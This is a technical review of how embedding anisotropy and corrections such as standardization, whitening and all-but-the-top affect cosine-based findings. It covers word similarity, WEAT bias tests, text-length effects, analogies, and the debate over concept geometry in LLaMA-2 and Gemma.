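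Ethayarajh defined a word's self-similarity as the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the average cosine between random words as a baseline. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors there are almost as specific to their context as they can be.

Ethayarajh found that upper layers are both more anisotropic and more context-specific, but the second result may partly reflect the subtraction of the anisotropy baseline. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the adjusted self-similarity can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.99, it would be at most 0.01, making a word look highly context-specific even if it had exactly the same vector in every sentence.

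Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurements after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine. The table compares their results with Ethayarajh's conclusions.

| Ethayarajh's conclusion | With five coordinates removed |
|---|---|
| Random words have high cosines in nearly all layers, and almost 1 in GPT-2's last | The average cosine is at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models |
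| In GPT-2's last layer, a word's occurrences are hardly more alike than random words | They are clearly more alike, in every layer of every model |
| Words in the same GPT-2 sentence are no more alike than random words | Similarity within sentences rises steadily through the layers and differs less between models |
| On average, a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors | Not retested |

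The first result partly follows from the method, because removing the coordinates that raise the average cosine must lower it. But if all 768 coordinates had contributed equally, removing five would have lowered it by less than 1%. The second result is more informative, because the choice of coordinates did not guarantee that occurrences of the same word would stand out. The vectors already contained the information about which word a token is before the coordinates were removed.

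The fourth conclusion has a different problem. Ethayarajh reports an explained share of less than 0.05 before any adjustment, but it should be at least about 0.37 in BERT's last layer. Ethayarajh defined this share as the largest squared singular value of a matrix whose rows are a word's vectors, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For vectors of equal length, the share can't be lower than their average cosine. Random tokens in BERT's last layer already have an average cosine of 0.37, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that.

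The calculation probably centered each word's vectors first, as standard software for principal components does. Centering removes the word's average vector, which is the most obvious static embedding for it. The 5% would then mean only that the remaining variation does not lie along a single line, so it wouldn't be evidence that static embeddings are poor replacements for contextual ones.

### Word meaning in the last layers

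Earlier studies had found that cosines from the last layers of these models barely match human judgments of word similarity. The usual explanation was that the last layers specialize in predicting words and lose more general information. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 rated word pairs from four datasets. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared several corrections.

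Standardization worked best, improving the match with human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. The last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Replacing each vector's coordinates with their ranks also helped in every layer, though often less. The late layers therefore still contained the information about word meaning, but a few coordinates kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

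Other corrections failed in GPT-2's last layer. Centering left the scores low there and in XLNet's last layer, where a few coordinates still dominated the cosine. All-but-the-top, with seven components deleted, failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of components significantly helped GPT-2.

This last failure is odd for a method designed to delete high-variance directions, and Timkey and van Schijndel don't explain it. The offset left by the original algorithm's uncentered projection, described earlier, could be responsible. In GPT-2's last layer, the three largest contributors supply 97% of the average cosine, so they account for nearly all of the mean. If they also have the most variance, the algorithm replaces each of them with a large constant, however many components it deletes. Projecting the centered vector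 instead would test this explanation.

*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021) broadly confirms that late layers retain meaning. It tests the same four models on more tasks, covering word similarity, analogies and sentence classification. Combining standardization with all-but-the-top gave the best results on the word tasks, especially in the higher layers, and the order of the two steps mattered little. The paper states the original algorithm with its uncentered projection, and standardizing before or after it would remove the leftover offset, so this result fits the explanation above.

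In the classification tests, Sajjad and colleagues trained a neural network on the finished embeddings. Standardization raised accuracy with XLNet's last layer from 66.6% to 82.2% on the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. On sentiment classification, accuracy changed by at most about one point for all models, and the changes were not significant.

The exception was RoBERTa, where standardization lowered the word-task scores of the last two layers. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that these layers have very little variance, so standardizing them amplifies noise. But multiplying all coordinates by the same factor leaves cosines unchanged, so low overall variance can't explain the drop. The explanation requires some coordinates to have much less variance than others and also be noisier. Timkey and van Schijndel did not see this drop, so it may depend on the tasks or on the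 method for building word vectors.

Standardization also changed a finding about which BERT layers are most useful for recognizing parts of speech. Researchers had trained a penalized linear classifier on the coordinates of all layers, then counted how many of the most useful coordinates came from each layer. The last layer contributed least with the original embeddings but was among the top contributors after standardization. The effect of a penalty on large weights depends on each coordinate's scale, so the original ranking partly reflected scale. The new ranking isn't necessarily right, because standardization removes differences in variance, which Sajjad and colleagues warn can indicate how important a coordinate is to the model.

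### Bias tests under whitening

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines to measure stereotypes. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = [average cosine of w with the words in A] − [average cosine of w with the words in B]

The effect size d is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If d is positive, X is more closely associated with A than Y is. To test significance, one repeatedly shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often the shuffled difference exceeds the real one.

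In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard versions of WEAT on seven models before and after ZCA whitening. PCA whitening would have given the same results because it produces the same cosines. The table has separate counts for tests that crossed the 5% significance threshold and tests in which the effect size d changed sign. The sign-change counts come from the paper's full list of effect sizes.

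| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Tests with changed significance | Tests with changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 4 | 1 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 3 | 2 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 6 |

The association lost significance in 12 of the 70 cases and gained it in 10. The sign changed in 12 cases, although two of these started at almost zero. Only six cases changed in both significance and sign. GPT-2's association of mathematics with men and the arts with women went from −0.58 to 0.69, but neither value was significant, so Ono and colleagues class the result as stable. In the BERT version of SimCSE, one racial association counts as "disappearing" because d fell from 0.50 to 0.32.

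There is strong evidence for opposite associations before and after whitening in only one case. In the original GPT-2 vectors, weapons were associated with pleasant words and musical instruments with unpleasant ones (d = −0.87). After whitening, these associations were reversed (d = 1.05). The test is one-sided, so the first result counts as non-significant, and Ono and colleagues record a new association rather than a reversal.

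The average cosine predicts these changes poorly. RoBERTa has one of the highest averages but only one change in significance, while word2vec has the lowest average and three changes. This is expected, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves s(w) unchanged. Multiplying every cosine by the same positive factor also changes neither d nor the outcome of the shuffling test. Anisotropy must therefore affect the results by changing some cosines more than others. Ono and colleagues suggest that real associations lose significance because severe anisotropy squeezes cosines into a very narrow range, but a uniform squeeze would not have this effect.

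Whether the whitened results are more accurate depends on the model. Ono and colleagues checked the cosines against human ratings of word similarity. On WordSim-353, whitening raised the rank correlation from 0.263 to 0.620 for GPT-2, from 0.560 to 0.658 for BERT, from 0.446 to 0.559 for RoBERTa and from 0.477 to 0.586 for GloVe. The two SimCSE models showed no significant change on either word-similarity test, and word2vec got slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other. These three models, for which whitening had no clear benefit on word similarity, account for 10 of the 22 changes in significance.

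The tests comparing flowers with insects and instruments with weapons offer another check, because people's associations with these words are well established. The expected association was significant in 10 of 14 cases before whitening and in 13 afterwards. The four cases that became significant were all in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. The one that lost significance was in the RoBERTa version of SimCSE, where the association between instruments and pleasantness fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

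The whitened results are probably more accurate for GPT-2. For word2vec and the SimCSE models, whitening changes the results, but there is little reason to prefer the new ones. The race and gender tests have no correct answers to check against, because they try to measure the model's own associations. Eight of the 12 associations that lost significance come from three similar race tests, so they aren't eight independent findings. Ono and colleagues used one reference corpus and one softening constant, and for the Transformers they fitted the whitening to sentences although the tests compare words. They recommend reporting results both with and without whitening.

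### Longer texts look more alike

An offset can also make cosine depend on the length of a text. Many studies represent a text by the average of its token vectors. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as μ + σε, where ε is random noise with variance one in each of d coordinates. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged but divides the size of the noise by √n, so longer texts end up closer to μ. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

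1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)], where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

A test with random vectors confirmed the length effect. The vectors had 4,096 coordinates, σ = 1 and a mean of norm 10, which makes ρ about 41. The formula gives two texts made of such vectors an expected cosine of 0.20 at 10 tokens each and 0.71 at 100, though neither text has any content.

Length matters most at an intermediate offset, when ρ is about equal to the number of tokens. Without an offset, the expected cosine is 0 at every length, and with an extremely large one it is close to 1 at every length. Mitra and Kumar overlook this when they explain why length had almost no effect on averaged vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. They attribute the result to weak anisotropy and a small ρ, but by their definition a small ρ means a strong offset.

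Mitra and Kumar's main application concerns claims that code models process other programming languages through Python and that multilingual models work internally in English. They compared solutions to 164 problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they measured how much more similar the solutions in the other languages were to the Python solution than to one another. In four code models, the ratio between the lengths of the shortest and longest solutions explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this score. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German sentences.

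Length clearly affects these comparisons, but Mitra and Kumar misread the direction. They argue that Python's short programs make it look more similar to the other languages, but their formula predicts the opposite. With ρ = 41, a Python program of 50 tokens and a Java program of 100 have an expected cosine of 0.62, while Java and Go programs of 100 tokens each have 0.71. The regression results fit this prediction, since Python's score was higher when the lengths were more equal. Length should therefore make Python look less central, so it can't explain why earlier researchers found Python central.

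Mitra and Kumar recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of cosine. It compares two matrices, X and Y, whose rows are the vectors of matched tokens:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With CKA, length explained less than 1% of the variation in Mistral, and in one code model the effect of length on Python's score changed sign. CKA between English and French averaged 0.9997, which Mitra and Kumar take as evidence that the model's representations of the two languages really converge.

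A CKA near 1 is weak evidence of convergence. Mitra and Kumar's formula for centered kernel alignment has no centering, despite the name, so a strong offset in both matrices pushes the result towards 1 even if the two offsets point in different directions. Using few tokens has the same effect, because a few random vectors in thousands of dimensions are all nearly at right angles, so two such sets have similar patterns of pairwise similarity. Mitra and Kumar required only three matched tokens per pair. They also matched only tokens spelled the same way in both languages, which are probably more alike than the rest.

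They did not test centering, the most direct remedy. Under their model, subtracting μ gives unrelated texts an expected cosine of 0 at every length. But it would not remove the length effect for translations. What a text and its translation share takes the place of μ in the formula, and averaging over more tokens still reduces the noise relative to it. Comparisons between languages therefore need texts of similar length even after centering.

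### Findings that survived

Some findings change little after correction. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, tested whether models understand compounds such as "eager beaver". They compared each compound with a true synonym ("hardworking person"), a word-by-word replacement ("impatient rodent") and random words. In BERT, "eager beaver" had an average cosine of 0.78 with the synonym, 0.86 with the word-by-word replacement and 0.92 with the random words. Across English and Portuguese, the models generally failed to rank synonyms above the alternatives.

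Such high cosines with random words suggest an offset or rogue dimensions, so He and colleagues standardized the embeddings of five models and computed rank correlations between the synonym similarities before and after. Of the 40 correlations, 38 were above 0.85. The lowest was 0.65, for whole English sentences with uninformative contexts in LLaMA 2, and they left explaining it to future work.

This check supports the finding less than the high correlations suggest. It shows that the same compounds had relatively high or low similarity to their synonyms before and after standardization. But the main finding compares synonyms with other replacements, and He and colleagues did not repeat that comparison after standardization. If standardization had lowered every cosine with random words and left the cosines with synonyms unchanged, the correlations would have been perfect, but the conclusion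 would have changed.

In multilingual BERT, the average cosine between random tokens is 0.24 to 0.27 in the six languages that Rajaee and Pilehvar tested, but no coordinate contributes more than 4.1% of it. In English BERT, the largest coordinate contributed 38.5% in the same test. The anisotropy of multilingual BERT therefore does not come from a few coordinates, and Timkey and van Schijndel's claim that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space does not hold for every model. Training on many languages does not explain the difference, since one coordinate contributes almost 90% of the average cosine of about 0.96 in XLM-R, which is also multilingual.

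Correction still helped multilingual BERT. Rajaee and Pilehvar sorted its embeddings into seven clusters, centered each cluster and removed its 12 strongest directions. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity (times 100) from 60.82 to 71.99 for English and from 51.76 to 64.26 for Arabic. When they estimated the clusters and directions from English, the Arabic score rose only to 52.76, but the score for comparing Spanish with English sentences rose from 31.26 to 43.82, compared with 46.23 when they used each language's own clusters. The model's dominant directions are spread across many coordinates, so a search for rogue dimensions would have found nothing to correct.

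## What correction changes in analogies and concept directions

Researchers compare differences between embeddings as well as the embeddings themselves. If "queen" minus "king" is nearly the same vector as "woman" minus "man", that vector can represent the change from male to female. Some claims about how language models organize concepts depend on the angles between these differences. Subtracting the mean leaves the angles unchanged, but whitening can change them greatly.

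### Two tests of analogy

Let v₁ to v₄ be the vectors for the four words in the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", in that order. The usual test is to compute t = v₂ − v₁ + v₃ and find the word whose vector has the highest cosine with t. The other test measures how close v₂ − v₁ and v₄ − v₃ are to parallel.

Centering can't change the result of the parallel test, because the mean cancels:

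(v₂ − μ) − (v₁ − μ) = v₂ − v₁

In the search test, the three vectors have coefficients 1, −1 and 1. These add up to one, so one copy of the mean remains:

(v₂ − μ) − (v₁ − μ) + (v₃ − μ) = t − μ

Centering therefore shifts the target by the same amount as every candidate, which can change the cosines between the target and the candidates, and so change the answer. In the earlier four-point example, if the target falls on A and the candidates are B and C, the answer is C before centering and B after.

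Rescaling the vectors to length one can affect even the parallel test. The step from (1, 0) to (1, 1) equals the step from (3, 0) to (3, 1), but after rescaling, the two steps have lengths of 0.77 and 0.32 and are no longer quite parallel.

### Analogy scores before and after correction

Mu and Viswanath ran the search test on roughly 9,000 questions about meaning, such as which state a city is in, and 10,500 about grammar. All-but-the-top raised word2vec's accuracy from 72.93% to 73.44%, or about 100 more correct answers, and GloVe's from 76.89% to 77.15%, or about 50 more. RAND-WALK gained 0.17 percentage points and TSCCA gained 0.05.

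They suggest that the gains are small because the mean and some dominant components cancel when v₁ is subtracted from v₂. They do cancel in the difference, but adding v₃ brings back one copy of the mean and v₃'s own dominant components. A likelier reason is that the leading candidates all lie close to the target and so have similar components along the mean and the dominant directions. Removing these components therefore rarely changes which candidate ranks first. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the mean, because the original algorithm adds part of the mean back.

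The totals combine gains and losses on different types of analogy. Word2vec gained 1.70 points on world capitals and lost 1.16 on verb endings, while GloVe lost 1.21 on turning adjectives into adverbs. For the skip-gram vectors with 900 and 1,000 coordinates, the published totals fell by about a quarter of a point. However, at 900 coordinates, the separate scores for meaning and grammar imply almost no change in the total.

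Sajjad and colleagues ran similar tests on contextual models, after averaging each word's vectors over 50 to 200 sentences. The table gives last-layer scores multiplied by 100. The first row is the average of their eight word-similarity scores. Google and MSR are sets of analogy questions, and SemEval tests how strongly word pairs share a relation.

| Test | BERT: none | BERT: standardization | BERT: all-but-the-top | XLNet: none | XLNet: standardization | XLNet: all-but-the-top |
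|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 55.2 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 44.8 | 70.5 | 57.7 |
| Google analogies | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| MSR analogies | 82.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| SemEval relations | 18.8 | 19.3 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 22.1 |

Standardization raised XLNet's word-similarity average by 26 points but its analogy scores by only about 2. This is surprising in a layer where one coordinate averages 180, but a very large offset does little harm to a search with a fixed target. If μ is much longer than the rest of each vector, the cosine between the target t and a candidate x is approximately

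1 − ‖(t − x)⊥‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

where ⊥ marks the part perpendicular to μ. The search then picks the candidate closest to the target, ignoring differences along μ, and that is a reasonable way to answer. A word-similarity test must also compare the distances of different pairs, which depend partly on how far each word lies from the mean. This may explain why XLNet could solve analogies with vectors that did poorly on word similarity.

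### Parallelograms under stronger corrections

In a perfect analogy, v₂ − v₁ and v₄ − v₃ are the same vector d, so the four points form a parallelogram. Centering, standardization, whitening and all-but-the-top all have the form z = A(x − μ), which turns both differences into Ad. The corrected points therefore still form a parallelogram, unless d lies entirely in the deleted directions. In the opening example, "elephant" minus "mouse" and "truck" minus "wristwatch" are both (0, 2). Deleting the size coordinate removes this difference, so "elephant" and "mouse" become identical and the relation is lost.

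The difference vectors in real analogies are only approximately parallel, so a linear correction can change the angle between them. The table shows the effect on three pairs of differences when the principal components have variances 9 and 1.

| Differences | Original cosine | After whitening | After deleting the top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
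| (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. It also turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.33, 1) and (0.33, −1), which point in largely opposite directions. Whitening thus gives more weight to the differences' components in the weak direction. The differences in the third row agree in the weak direction and disagree in the strong one, so whitening makes them more alike.

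The case in the third row occurs in real models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for parallelograms among vectors that represent concepts in language models. The parallelograms became much more exact after they removed distracting directions such as word length. They chose directions known to be irrelevant, which need not be the high-variance directions that all-but-the-top removes.

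*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses whitening to expose the opposite error, in which a strong direction makes a poor pattern look good. The paper models each embedding as a sum of one vector per concept and measures how much of the embeddings' variance this explains. In a two-dimensional example, a dominant direction keeps this share high although the embeddings don't fit the pattern, and whitening lowers it to 0.509. Embeddings that fit the pattern exactly score 1 before and after whitening. But in another example, noise lowers the whitened score to 0.564, so a low score can also mean that whitening has amplified noise around a real pattern.

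Normalizing flows may not preserve even exact parallelograms. The coupling layer y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + x₁² moves (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) to (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5). The difference between the first two points and the difference between the last two were both (1, 0), but they become (1, 1) and (1, 3). Adding the first difference to the third point now gives a search target of (2, 3), while the correct answer is at (2, 5).

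### The case for measuring angles after whitening

Whitening is central to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), by Park, Choe and Veitch. They study the last step of a language model, which turns the context x into a vector λ(x) and gives each possible next word y an output vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). They represent a concept such as male→female by the average difference between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen".

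Their first argument is that the model's predictions do not determine the angles between these differences. For any invertible matrix A and any vector β, one can replace

γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x)

This adds the same number to every word's score, so the probabilities don't change. But A can change the angle between two concepts to almost any value, so ordinary angles may not be meaningful.

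Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both changes at once. Park and colleagues prove that, with enough separable concepts, this inner product also converts the direction that detects a concept in the model's output into the direction that changes the concept when added to λ(x).

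To find such a product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the directions of d mutually separable concepts. The assumption implies that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. They have no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity, which gives

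⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

This is the inner product after whitening. The first argument no longer applies to it, because whitened angles are the same for every A. But the angles still depend on how words are weighted. Park and colleagues weight every vocabulary item equally, and weighting by frequency, as Yokoi and colleagues do, would generally produce different angles.

### Results for 27 concepts

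Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each concept. They compared the difference between the words in each pair with a concept direction estimated from the other pairs. For every concept except thing→part, these differences matched the direction better than differences between random words did. This is good evidence that many concepts have a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that the directions of different concepts are at right angles.

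Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, while related concepts such as verb forms and language pairs were not. Surprisingly, the ordinary inner product gave similar results in LLaMA-2. The largest exception was frequent→infrequent, whose inner products with many separable concepts were large before whitening and much smaller after it. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model, the pattern appeared only with the causal inner product.

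Park and colleagues suggest that the origin has a special meaning in Gemma because the model uses the same vectors for input and output. But an offset cancels in every difference between vectors, so it can't be the explanation. Unequal variances are a more plausible cause.

They also tested whether a concept's direction can change the model's output. They added a multiple α of Cov(γ)⁻¹g to λ(x), where g is the concept's direction. With the context "Long live the", adding the male→female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and, as α increased, pushed "king" out of the top five. The change barely affected the odds of "King" against "king", as the theory predicts.

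These results add little independent evidence about the angles. The change in the log-odds of word y′ against word y is exactly

α gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ [γ(y′) − γ(y)]

which is α times the causal inner product of the concept and the word difference. It is the same in every context, so testing many contexts repeats one measurement. The formula does give the angles a practical meaning, because changing one concept leaves another alone when the two are at right angles.

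*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some outside support. It reports that when a network was trained to break output vectors into simpler features, the features had no coherent meaning without whitening. The evidence is a set of examples for individual words, which is weaker than a quantitative test.

### Random directions are also nearly at right angles

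Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening would produce such right angles for almost any concepts. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 coordinates and 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048.

The formula applies when all directions have equal variance, and whitening brings about exactly that condition. For differences between random word pairs, the typical size of the cosine is about

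√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. If 2,048-coordinate vectors had an IsoScore of 0.05, this would be about 0.10 before whitening and 0.022 afterwards. Whitening therefore brings unrelated directions closer to right angles whether or not they represent concepts, so the many near-zero values that Park and colleagues found are weak evidence for their theory.

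The nonzero values are more informative, but some could come from words shared between lists. The lists for two of the verb concepts both contain "accept", paired with "accepts" in one and "accepted" in the other. Even if the vectors for these three words had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the two differences from "accept" would have a cosine of 0.5.

The language pairs provide better evidence for Park and colleagues' claim. The English→French direction had small ordinary inner products with French→German and French→Spanish, but large ones after whitening. The word lists were the same before and after whitening, so shared words alone can't explain the increase. A general tendency for directions to become orthogonal can't explain it either.

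### Hierarchies and made-up categories

The criticism mainly targets a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which gives a vector to a category such as "animal" instead of to a contrast between two words. If P is the vector for "animal" and C the vector for "mammal", the theory predicts that P is at right angles to C − P after whitening. Intuitively, going from "animal" to "mammal" adds information without making the thing described any more or less of an animal. The paper tests this prediction on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

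Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on made-up categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects, and saw the same right angles. The right angles also appeared with random output vectors from an untrained model. The follow-up had represented sets of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, as the corners of a geometric figure. Random categories formed such figures too, as expected when there are far more dimensions than categories.

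One reason for the right angles is that every mammal is also on the list of animals. Suppose the word vectors have length one and are all at right angles, and each category's vector is the average of its members. If the parent category has n words, then

P·P = 1/n and P·C = 1/n, so P·(C − P) = 0

This holds for any subset of any list of words. Golechha and colleagues give a similar example but sum the members instead of averaging them. With their three-word parent and one-word child, summing would give 1 − 3 = −2, so the example works only with averages.

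The critics also object that the method places "joy" and "sadness" at right angles although the two are opposites. Park replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism, that the plot behind this claim was made without estimating a vector for "joy". When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions in Gemma-2B, so the method doesn't treat the two emotions as unrelated. Park's side also argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so one shouldn't expect their vectors to point in opposite directions.

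Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described three new ones:

- With a random category as the parent, P was no longer at right angles to C − P. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the result. P appears in both vectors, so for an unrelated C their inner product is about −‖P‖².
- Shuffling the output vectors among the words, while keeping each child list inside its parent list, still produced right angles. This confirms that overlapping lists are enough.
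- Estimating parent and child from separate words removed the right angles for shuffled vectors but not for the real ones.

The last comparison is the strongest evidence in the dispute. With separate words, P·C can equal P·P only if mammals not used to estimate P have the same component along P as the animals that were. The model's vectors must therefore contain a shared "animal" component that extends to new words. The critics called the new controls much better but still worried about using the method to steer models.

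A shared component does not require a special geometry of concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical structure from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate narrower categories. The same pattern appears in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

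### Controls for separate concepts

Park's new controls test hierarchies, so they don't show whether separate concepts, such as language and gender, are perpendicular for any reason other than whitening. Forcing directions apart also doesn't prove that they represent the right concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty for overlap between concept directions and warns that too strong a penalty would probably produce random perpendicular directions that don't represent the concepts.

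The 27-concept test could be repeated with the output vectors shuffled among the words and the word lists unchanged. If the near-zero inner products and the blocks of related concepts both reappeared, they would not depend on meaning. Estimating each concept only from words that no other concept uses would remove the effect of overlap between word lists. If related concepts still had large inner products and separable ones stayed near zero, that would support the theory.

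As a further control, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) compares embeddings with random vectors that have the same covariance and go through the same steps. This matters because whitening distorts even pure noise when it is fitted to the same vectors it transforms. For 5,000 standard Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates, it lowers the standard deviation of their lengths from 0.707 to 0.649. The same comparison for concept directions would show how many near-right angles to expect from the covariance and the whitening alone.

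Near-zero cosines will remain hard to interpret even with these controls, because random directions also produce them. Predictions of large angles or side effects are more useful. One could choose pairs of concepts whose ordinary and whitened angles disagree, add each concept's direction at an earlier layer, and measure which other concepts change in the output. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, the inner product would not automatically determine the result the way it does at the last step.
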